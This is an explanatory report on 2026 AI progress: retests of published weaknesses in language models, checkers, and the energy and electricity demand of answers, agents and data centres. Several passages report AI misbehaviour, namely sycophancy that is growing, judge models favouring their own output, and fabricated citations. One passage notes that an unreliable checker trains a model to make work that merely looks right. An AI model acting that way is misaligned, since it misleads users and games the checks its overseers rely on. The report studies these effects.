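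The checker has to be very good. If it wrongly accepts one bad proof in a hundred, it will pass about 50 bad ones along with the five good ones. In the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when only 6.3% was good enough, so at most about a third of the work it accepted was good enough. Developers can also use a reliable checker to reward correct answers during training, but an unreliable one would teach a model to produce work that merely looks right.

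Much of the evidence fits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the publicly released model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers. Epoch's models did best at programming and data analysis, where running the code exposes many errors, and worst at judging which finding matters. Checking is also getting easier. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. The achievement was making the proof checkable, since Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

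The court cases are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the proposal, because invented cases still reach judges even though it is very easy to check whether a case exists. The proposal holds only if it refers to checks that somebody has built into the training or the harness, not checks that a careful user could make. Even then, confirming that a case exists does not confirm that it supports the argument, as HalluHard showed with research papers.

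Easy checking may not fully explain the models' success in mathematics. Anyone could have checked a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture decades ago, but that did not help people or computers find one. If brute force was hopeless, as Tao's remark implies, the model must have been good at choosing what to try. The unit distance proof was also not especially easy to check, since it took nine experts.

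How easily work can be checked also does not predict which model will do it better. Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, although programs can check much of the work in both fields. The developer's choice of what to train for presumably matters as well.

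The freelance projects count against the strongest version of the proposal. The models' success rate on them rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, even though no program can reliably tell whether a ring design or an animation is good enough, and the index counts only the agent's final submission. Models can evidently improve quickly without an accurate automated check. They were still much further from perfect on these projects than in mathematics, which is consistent with a weaker version of the proposal, that good checks speed up progress but are not necessary for it.

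Tasks that are easy to check also tend to have clear instructions, and developers train models heavily on them, so the evidence cannot separate these causes. Researchers could separate them by giving one model the same tasks with and without an accurate checker, varying the number of attempts and keeping the instructions equally clear. If clear instructions matter most, the checker should make little difference.

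## Which reported weaknesses have lasted

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated old experiments on newer models to find out whether weaknesses reported two or three years ago have gone away. Court records and freelance projects show some of what current models get wrong, but not whether those older weaknesses have lasted.

### Fifty findings and twenty models

The Stanford researchers Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, on subjects including sycophancy, cultural bias and the handling of long documents. The original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, and the researchers reused their prompts, according to a Russian news report, TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026). They tested 20 models, both small and large, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September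 2026. Only some of the models have public weights.

For each finding, Queen and Zou measured how strong the effect was in the newer models relative to the effect reported in the original paper. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and 0 means it has disappeared. They fitted a trend line to these values by release date and read off its value on 30 September 2026. If a fifth or less of the original effect remained, they called the finding expired.

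By this rule, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. The table sorts the findings about false statements and reasoning.

| Verdict | False statements | Reasoning and use of context |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | Fabricated citations; giving up a correct answer when the user objects | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic in other bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; overthinking simple sums |
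| Weakened | Errors in niche subjects; invented names of software packages | The reversal curse; two-hop questions; instructions spread over several turns |

The findings that persisted or strengthened are mostly about preferences and judgment. Models that grade other models' work favor their own output more than before, and their praise depends more on what the user seems to like. Models asked for random numbers pick some much more often than others, and this bias has also grown.

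### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

The reversal curse is a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from how it learned it. Suppose the training text often includes the sentence "The author of *The Glass Harbour* is Maria Ortega" (an invented novel) but never mentions Ortega first. A model may then answer "Who wrote *The Glass Harbour*?" correctly but fail on "What did Maria Ortega write?" A person who knows the first fact usually knows the second. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting later words from earlier ones, so this model was trained to produce the author from the title but never the title from the author. The difficulty largely disappears if the sentence is in the prompt, where the model can read it.

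A two-hop question requires combining two facts, as in "In which country was the author of *The Glass Harbour* born?" A model may correctly name the author, and correctly give the birthplace when asked about that person by name, but still fail to combine the two facts, especially if it has to answer without first writing down the author's name.

In both cases the model has the information but cannot recall it from the question. Zhong and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4o picked out author lists that it could not produce unaided. More reasoning or retrieval may therefore reduce the weakness, even without new facts in the training data.

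### Fabricated references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the fabrication rate of current frontier models as at or approaching zero.

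The finding could have been classed as "expired" even with a much worse result. The threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, which would leave about one citation in nine fake.

Scientific papers still contain many fake references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This is consistent with the re-test, because people wrote those papers with models from 2025 or earlier and a low hallucination rate can still produce a large total.

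The re-test also checked only whether the cited works exist. HalluHard showed that a model can cite a real source that does not support its claim, so unsupported claims may not have fallen as much as invented works.

### A cured cause or a famous example

A model may pass a test that earlier models failed because it is more capable or because it Saw the answer in training. For example, chatbots' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" became a popular joke, so a model trained on text from 2025 could answer "three" without being able to count. Reusing a paper's original prompts allows a fair comparison with its results, but the model is also more likely to have seen those prompts than new ones.

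Some newer models have evidently learned about recent research papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Konan et al., 2026) gave models only the titles of 60 papers submitted to the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them and named the first author correctly in all 27 cases where it gave a name. It recognised none of 20 invented titles. The older Claude Opus 4.6 recognised one of the 60, and GPT-6.1 Sol recognised none, although a model may have trained on a paper without recognising its title. If models train on papers that describe their predecessors' failures, they may get the well-known examples right even though their developers didn't set out to fix them.

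*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models scored sharply lower on coding problems published after their release or training cutoff. These are older models, but comparing scores on old and new problems would work equally well today.

Whether memorisation could explain why a reported weakness has disappeared depends on the task. A model could easily have memorised the number of r's in "strawberry", but there are too many possible base-9 sums to memorise, so a model that gets random ones right must have learned a method. It might have learned that method by practising this exact kind of exercise, in which case the method may not help with other unfamiliar rules. Spelling the word out first is also a known remedy for letter-counting errors.

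A model can't write a literature review just by knowing that ChatGPT once invented references. It has to know real papers, find them or leave gaps. But newer models may look better than they are on the topics of 2023, because three more years of material on those topics has accumulated in training data. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models detect fake citations, found a large effect of this kind. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of real papers from 2021–2023 as fake and 79% of those from 2024–2025. Two other models held steady on the newer papers, so the problem is not universal. A model can also lower its share of fake citations by citing only famous works, which helps the user but doesn't improve the model's knowledge of obscure ones.

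The best check would be to rerun each expired test with new prompts of the same difficulty. Many of the improvements appear to be real, because GPT-6 Astra also learned the rules of private ARC-AGI-3 games that it could hardly have memorised. But this doesn't show which of the 22 findings expired partly because of familiarity with the prompts.

### How the choices affect the totals

If the 50 findings were a random sample of all published findings about language models, the 44% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. But Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which probably makes the share higher than it would be in a random sample. A result often becomes famous because its effect was unusually large, and such effects tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment, even on the same model. Developers also hear about famous failures and have a reason to fix them.

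The balance of subjects has only a small effect on the share of findings that expired. Five of the nine findings on reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven on sycophancy and deception and 11 of the other 30. Doubling the number of reasoning findings, with the same share expiring, would raise the overall share only from 44% to 46%. The choice of findings within each subject matters more, since letter counting has expired and the reversal curse has not.

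The trend line combines results from several models, which can hide large differences between them. In a simplified example, the original paper found an error on 50% of questions, and the end of the line is the average of the five newest models. If four of those models now err on 2% of questions and the fifth on 30%, the average is 7.6%, or 0.15 of the original effect, and the finding counts as expired even though one model still errs often. If the fifth errs on 60%, the average is 13.6%, or 0.27 of the original effect, and the finding counts as merely weakened even though the other four rarely err. The individual results are therefore more useful than the verdict for someone choosing a model.

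The fitted trend line can also cross zero. Older models preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people, and this finding counts as expired because the trend has reversed, although a preference for human abstracts would still be a bias.

TechInsider reports that effects last about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived, overthinking simple arithmetic, lasted a month and a half after publication. At the other end, a tendency to describe Black women stereotypically as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average is not a reliable guide to how long a new finding will last, because more than half of the 50 effects have not expired and their full lifespans are unknown.

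### Old models in new papers

Six weeks is hardly enough time for a developer to read a paper, retrain a model and release it, so the models that don't overthink were probably well into development when the paper came out. Many findings are already out of date by publication.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family, and only three studies clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model.

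Iacono chose the 40 studies to cover a wide range of tasks, with an AI model's help in finding candidates, so the figures don't describe the field as a whole, but they do show how easily a dated observation becomes a general claim. Turner's example is an April 2026 paper in the journal PLOS One that tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions.

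Researchers often cannot re-test the original model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names fifteen models, ten of which were no longer available by 17 August 2026. If the original is unavailable and a re-test gives a different result, researchers may struggle to tell whether the models or the test changed.

Old evidence may still be right, however. Iacono expects scores and rankings to become outdated quickly, but says patterns of errors may last longer, and findings about how people trust or use a model may last longer still. A newer model can also be hardly better than the old one.

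### Little progress in screening papers

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, October 2026) compared eight new models with seven older ones at screening papers for systematic reviews. A systematic review tries to gather all the research on a question, and reviewers may have to go through thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers meet their criteria.

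They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones. If a model rightly includes TP papers, rightly excludes TN, wrongly includes FP and wrongly excludes FN, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The average rose only slightly, from 0.347 to 0.365. For example, if 100 of 1,000 papers belonged in the review, a model that found 60 of them and wrongly included 130 others would score 0.348. If it found the same 60 but wrongly included 120, it would score 0.364.

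Two of the new models screened the full set of 34,528 papers, and all eight screened a 5% sample. Scores varied more between reviews than between models, and the models mostly agreed with each other. Both results suggest that the task itself is part of the problem. Some criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract. But when Huotala and colleagues clarified the criteria, recall (the share of relevant papers found) improved only slightly, so vague wording is not the whole explanation.

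The study shows that not every weakness fades with the next release. It is weaker evidence of brittleness, because it did not compare matched familiar and unfamiliar versions of the task, and the original reviewers may have been wrong in some of the cases where the models disagreed with them.

### What remains of hallucination and brittleness

None of the findings in the table on false statements or reasoning still holds as strongly as first reported. The two hallucination findings that remain, errors in niche subjects and invented package names, both involve details that are rare in training data or absent from it. Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts that a model will have to guess such details. An invented package name is also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it.

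Models are still brittle in that they have some trouble reversing a fact, combining two facts and following instructions given over several turns. These weaknesses are narrower than a general inability to reason about anything new, and the best-known examples of that supposed inability, such as trouble with arithmetic in other bases, no longer apply. But the 50 findings end in late 2025, so they don't include failures that researchers first measured in 2026 models, such as GPT-5.6's loss of accuracy when a scientific task had an invalid premise, and those failures have had little time to fade.

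Queen and Zou tested what models write rather than the electricity they use to write it, so energy use needs separate evidence.

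## How much energy an answer uses

### A calculation from four numbers

To generate a token, a model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its active parameters. These are the parameters it uses for that token, which in many models are only a fraction of the total. The energy of an answer is therefore roughly

energy = (2 × active parameters × tokens ÷ effective speed) × power

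The effective speed is the number of operations a chip completes per second, so the part in brackets is the time the chip spends on the answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words. A chip with an effective speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second takes one second to do this. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1,500 watts, the answer uses 1,500 joules, or about 0.4 Wh. If the model first writes 20,000 reasoning tokens, the chip takes 41 seconds and the answer uses about 17 Wh.

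These inputs are close to those that Epoch AI chose in February 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. OpenAI does not publish the number of parameters, so Epoch AI used a deliberately high guess. The chip, Nvidia's H100, can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that it manages a tenth of that, partly on the evidence of prices. At full speed, a rented H100 could generate a million tokens of the open model Llama 3.1 405B for about 22 cents, but companies charged $3.50 on average. Unless their profits were large, their chips must have been running at a tenth of full speed or less. Epoch AI also assumed that the equipment draws 70% of its maximum power, which lowers the result from 0.4 to 0.3 Wh.

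The formula leaves out the energy used to read the prompt. This is negligible for a typed question but not for a long document, because the model relates every token to the others. Epoch AI put an answer with 10,000 tokens of input at about 2.5 Wh and one with 100,000 at almost 40 Wh. The formula also assumes that every output token takes the same energy. Yang and Armour (2026) found in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that the last tokens of very long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first, so 17 Wh may be somewhat low. The formula also omits the energy used by training and idle machines. The effective speed is the least certain input, and halving it doubles the result.

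### Why chips wait, and what engineers do about it

A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. When a model reads a prompt, many tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch the parameters and apply them to all the tokens together. The model generates output tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the active parameters again for every token. If the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time, but it still draws power.

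Batching reduces this waste. Each time the chip fetches the parameters, it advances many users' answers by one token. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a whole server with two chips running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Raising the load from 1 to 16 requests per second increased the server's power by only 16% but nearly quadrupled the number of tokens it generated, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models with the ML.ENERGY benchmark and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. But each user waits longer for each token.

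Sparse models, also known as mixture-of-experts models, divide many of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen 3 model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time with one that uses all of its 32 billion. The sparse model needed 28% as much energy per token. But the unused parameters still take up memory. A larger sparse Qwen 3 model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active, used more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model because it needed more chips.

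Another method is to store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the amount of data to fetch. In 28 matched pairs of models, Yang and Armour found that this cut energy by 27% on average and changed test scores by a median of only 0.15 points. They kept their chips fully loaded. When Chung and colleagues instead ran only 8 to 16 answers at once, the 8-bit versions used a median of 30% more energy, partly because converting between number formats takes extra work.

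A model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new one. A service can also keep these results between requests, so a follow-up question about a long document takes much less energy than the first. But the cache takes up more memory as the text grows, which leaves room for fewer users. On one chip, Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 long reasoning answers, which used roughly twice as much energy per token.

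In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, much as it would process a prompt. Good drafts reduce the number of steps the large model needs, but the computation used to produce poor ones is wasted.

### Measurements of single answers

Google has published the most complete measurement of a commercial chatbot's energy use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines held ready for busy periods added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads added another 0.02 Wh. The total excludes training, the user's device and the network outside the data centre. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient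 tenth of data centres gave 0.10 Wh.

Google calculates this median in an unusual way. It finds the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. A few very long answers therefore hardly affect the result. If, hypothetically, 90% of prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other 10% used 10 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 1.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts could therefore badly underestimate total energy use.

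Google also reports that the median energy it uses per prompt fell 33-fold in a year. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models, including small ones trained to imitate larger ones, and a factor of 1.4 to leaving machines idle less often. Some of the fall may therefore come from moving typical prompts to smaller models rather than from running the same model more efficiently.

When companies publish less, outsiders have to estimate the energy their models use. For *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) timed responses from 30 models and multiplied the time by each request's estimated share of a server's power. They estimated that a short answer from GPT-4o used 0.42 Wh. Their estimates for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranged from 7 Wh for a short prompt to 39 Wh for a long one, and those for DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 24 to 34 Wh, though all three models now have successors.

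The method depends heavily on guesses about hardware and batching. Jegham and colleagues assumed that eight requests share each server, and assuming sixteen would roughly halve every estimate. The method also counts all of the time before the first token appears, so it overestimates the model's energy use when a request waits in a queue.

Measuring open models directly avoids such guesses, but the results may not represent commercial services. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at the most efficient settings, Chung and colleagues measured an average of 0.05 Wh for a conversational answer and 1.3 Wh for a hard science question with reasoning on. These figures include only the energy used by the chips. Luo and colleagues measured 87 Wh for a competition mathematics problem, but they counted the whole server and ran one problem at a time.

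| Source | Answer | Method | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Conversation, open models | Measured, chips only, large batches | 0.05 |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | Measured, whole serving system | 0.24 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 500 tokens | Calculated | 0.3 |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 300 tokens | Inferred from response times | 0.42 |
| Chung and colleagues | Science question with reasoning, open models | Measured, chips only, large batches | 1.3 |
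| Jegham and colleagues | o3, 300 to 1,500 tokens | Inferred from response times | 7–39 |
| Luo and colleagues | Mathematics problem with reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B | Measured, whole server, one at a time | 87 |

### Why the figures differ so much

Estimates of energy use differ by a factor of about two depending on whether researchers count only the chips or the whole system. The chips drew 55–59% of the server's power in experiments by Luo and colleagues, and they accounted for 58% of the energy in Google's system.

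How busy the machines are affects energy use far more. With the same model on the same chips, Luo and colleagues' server used 29.8 joules per token when it solved mathematics problems one at a time and 0.92 joules per token when it served many conversations, a 32-fold difference. The two kinds of text also differ, but most of the gap probably comes from processing many requests together (batching). A test that runs one request at a time, such as the AI Energy Score, is therefore a fair way to rank models but a poor guide to how much energy a busy chatbot uses.

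The length of the answer matters about as much. For years, journalists and researchers repeated Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh. It was based on an assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, much more than most conversations need. Epoch AI's lower figure comes mainly from assuming a shorter answer, and partly from a newer chip.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment. After adjustment, 33 figures for a short chat answer still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that described a default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or a typical large commercial service, lay between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only one of the five, Google's, is a measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a few tenths of a watt-hour is a sound figure for a short answer from a 2025 chatbot. For mid-2026,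 *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Estimates of energy use are much less certain for answers with reasoning. Bahi's middle value is 4.7 Wh per answer, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues.

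Researchers' estimates of how much energy reasoning adds also differ, mainly because they compared different things. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models in the AI Energy Score tests used 30 times more power on average than models without reasoning. Chung and colleagues found a factor of 25, Yang and Armour found 3.7, and Luo and colleagues found less than 2. Chung and colleagues compared science questions with casual conversation. Luo and colleagues gave one model the same mathematics problems with reasoning on and off. Even with reasoning off, the model wrote nearly 6,000 tokens of working per competition problem, compared with 10,500 with it on. Reasoning increases energy use most, proportionally, when the model would otherwise have replied in a sentence or two.

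### Agents that work for minutes or hours

One instruction to an agent may set off dozens of runs of the model, and in each run the model reads the record of everything done so far. Early measurements give little information about how much energy useful agents use. According to *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), a study of software agents, one earlier set of measurements covered only small models that solved almost none of their tasks.

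Luo and colleagues tested a more capable agent, built on Qwen3.8-27B, on 50 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It used 830 watt-hours (2,989 kilojoules) per task, about 2,400 times Bahi's figure for a short chat answer. At the server's average power of 1,406 watts, a task took about 35 minutes. The chips drew about 800 watts while the model wrote and 150 watts while it waited for a command or test to finish, but the rest of the server kept running throughout. If such an agent had the server to itself for eight hours, it would use about 11 kilowatt-hours.

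A commercial service would fill the gaps with other customers' requests, so the same work should take less energy there, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger than 27 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies has measured their energy use, but users can estimate it by multiplying their token count by an estimated energy per token.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the electricity used by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.5. The median session used about 41 Wh and a typical working day about 1,300 Wh. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of heavier use in mid-2026. The 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 runs of the model and used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt. Hausfather's median session used about 600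 Wh, 15 times Couch's figure, but also involved 17 times as many tokens, so the two results imply similar energy use per token.

Both estimates depend on how much energy a cached token takes. In Hausfather's logs, 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent reread from the cache, and only 0.4% were new output. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, and both analysts assumed that cached text also takes a tenth of the energy. Hausfather varied this share from 1% to 25% and also tried other published conversion rates, which gave between 60 and 290 Wh per prompt. One of those rates was Couch's, which is based on Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4o, so the methods are not independent.

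Couch made one separate check of these figures, scaling them up by Anthropic's revenue. The result was that the company drew about 85 megawatts to run its models, close to an outside estimate of at least 80, so the figures are unlikely to be off by a factor of ten.

Ranking agents by token count alone can give the wrong order for energy use. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, HyperAgent processed the fewest tokens in total but used the most energy. The total counts cached and new tokens equally, though cached tokens take less energy to process.

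### What the companies publish

Google explains its method and breaks down its 0.24 Wh figure, but it has given no comparable figures for long reasoning answers or agents. OpenAI has disclosed less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but pointed out that Altman did not say which models or equipment it covers, or whether the average includes reasoning.

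The French company Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. The analysis gives the carbon emissions and water use of a 400-token answer, but not the electricity use. Willison (2026) still considered it the best data available, but noted that it does not separate training from use. According to Hausfather, Anthropic has published no figure per prompt or per token.

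As of October 2026, Bahi had found no company that had published energy measurements of a leading closed model working as an agent. Companies have disclosed most about short chat answers, which use the least energy. They may have commercial reasons for this, since outsiders could infer something about a model's size and a company's costs from the energy used per token. The best measurements of current reasoning models and agents are therefore of open models, which outsiders can run themselves.

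### Spending energy to make fewer errors

Many remedies for false answers and failed reasoning make a model write or read more. To measure the effect, Yang and Armour ran 44 configurations of open models on seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the median score by 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by 3.7.

The gain from reasoning varied greatly. Nvidia's Nemotron models improved by a median of 20.6 points, but eight of the 44 configurations, all Qwen models, did worse with reasoning on. Many of these reached their output limit before answering. In the four Qwen configurations whose scores fell most, this happened on 25–62% of requests, which used a great deal of energy without producing an answer.

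A higher token limit improves scores but uses more energy. When Yang and Armour raised the limit from about 32,000 tokens, four models gained 7 to 25 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. With the last doubling of the limit, each extra point took 1 Wh for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Choosing the right model can save more energy than switching off reasoning. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning averaged 77.6 points and used about 1,300 Wh per test. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a sparse model, scored 79.5 without reasoning and used 49 Wh. Among models that solved more than 80% of the competition problems, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, although differences in hardware explain some of that range. de Zarza et al. also found almost no correlation between models' energy use and how well they reasoned (0.109,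 where 1 is a perfect correlation).

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, suggests judging agents by energy per successful task rather than per token. This is an improvement, but it can still favour a less accurate model. Suppose a quick model uses 1 Wh per answer and is right half the time, while a reasoning model uses 3.7 Wh and is right 90% of the time. The quick model uses 2 Wh per correct answer and the reasoning model 4.1 Wh. But half of the quick model's answers are wrong, and the user may not be able to tell which ones.

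Less is known about the energy needed to prevent hallucinations, because researchers who count false statements rarely measure electricity use. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in HalluHard, but reading the pages it finds takes energy. Based on Epoch AI's figures, reading 10,000 tokens of web pages would make a short answer use about eight times as much energy. Generating ten answers to check whether they agree takes roughly ten times the energy of generating one. Extra reasoning also uses energy, and it did not lower Claude's hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions.

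Some improvements save energy, or need little extra, because they use information the system already has. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network that can use a model's internal state to decide whether the model should abstain, before it has written anything. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 and wrote far fewer tokens after OpenAI changed the harness to preserve the model's earlier work.

For a single user, electricity is seldom a reason to accept a less reliable answer. At $0.168 per kilowatt-hour, a typical American household price, a long reasoning answer that uses 17 Wh costs about 0.3 cents, and a programming task that uses 830 Wh costs about 14 cents. The chips cost far more than their electricity. Yang and Armour compared four kinds of hardware at equal output and put the purchase price at $24,000 to $34,000 and the electricity at $500 to $1,700 a year.

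## Total electricity demand and the room for improvement

The electricity for one answer costs a user very little, but data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. This estimate comes from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). It is about 1.7% of the world's electricity use that year, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh.

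Most data-centre electricity has gone to ordinary computing such as websites, storage and business software. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times what they used in 2025, so they used less than 155 TWh in 2025, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Nobody publishes the share that goes to language models, since the same data centres are also used to generate video and rank advertisements.

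### The official forecasts

| | Starting estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World, April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| World, 2026 update | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| United States, December 2024 | 176 TWh in 2023 (4.4% of US electricity) | 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028 |
| United States, June 2026 update | 192 TWh in 2024 (4.7%) | 649 TWh in 2030 (11.8%), range 521–843 TWh |

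The world figures come from the IEA, whose older forecast was reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The US figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the laboratory's 2023 estimate, and *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives the update.

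Both organisations work from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. They estimate how many are still running, multiply by the average power of each and add storage, networks and cooling. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

A server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle averages 3.2 kilowatts at 20% utilisation. If it idled at 3 kilowatts and its utilisation were 30%, it would average 4.5 kilowatts, which is 40% more. There are no good public measurements of idle power or utilisation for servers that answer users' requests. When Smith and colleagues raised both by ten percentage points, their forecast for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh. When they assumed that AI chips last four years instead of five, it fell to 590 TWh.

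Estimates of AI chip shipments are partly guesswork, because analysts often estimate revenue first and divide it by an assumed price per chip. Some recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are half as high as earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because the market is moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

The two forecasts don't fit together well. If the United States used 649 TWh in 2030 and the world 950, the rest of the world would use about 300, up from roughly 220 in 2024. That is hard to believe when Europe, India and the Gulf states are all planning large new sites. The IEA's own 2025 figure for the United States in 2030 was about 430 TWh. Part of the difference arises because Smith and colleagues had no data on how many of the custom AI chips designed by companies such as Google go abroad, so they counted them all as used in the United States. They also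 left out possible shortages of parts and grid power. The IEA treats these as real limits, since it expects the shortage of AI memory to last until at least late 2027 and some grid connections take five to ten years. If those limits hold, the forecast for the United States is probably too high.

Adding up announced projects would give a much worse forecast, because developers won't build many of them. By January 2026, large users, mostly data centres, had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 230 gigawatts, while the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts.

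### Training and inference

Smith and colleagues use figures from the research firm Omdia to assume that training took about 35% of the electricity used by American AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030, with inference taking the rest. Training's electricity use could still grow as its share falls. In their main forecast, AI servers use 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh, so training would use about 71 TWh, more than a third of what all American data centres used in 2024.

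Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary, because the answers a model generates for its own training look much like inference to the chip.

Short text answers can't account for the total. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. Agents could account for far more. Luo and colleagues measured 830 Wh for a programming task. At that rate, 500 million tasks a day would use about 150 TWh a year, roughly as much as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The companies have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between agents, video, training and other work.

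### Carbon and water

Electricity use, carbon emissions and water consumption don't always change together. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, but its operational emissions fell 2%, according to Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026). Emissions from its supply chain, which includes making chips and servers, rose 25%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that total emissions rose 18% and water consumption rose 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons.

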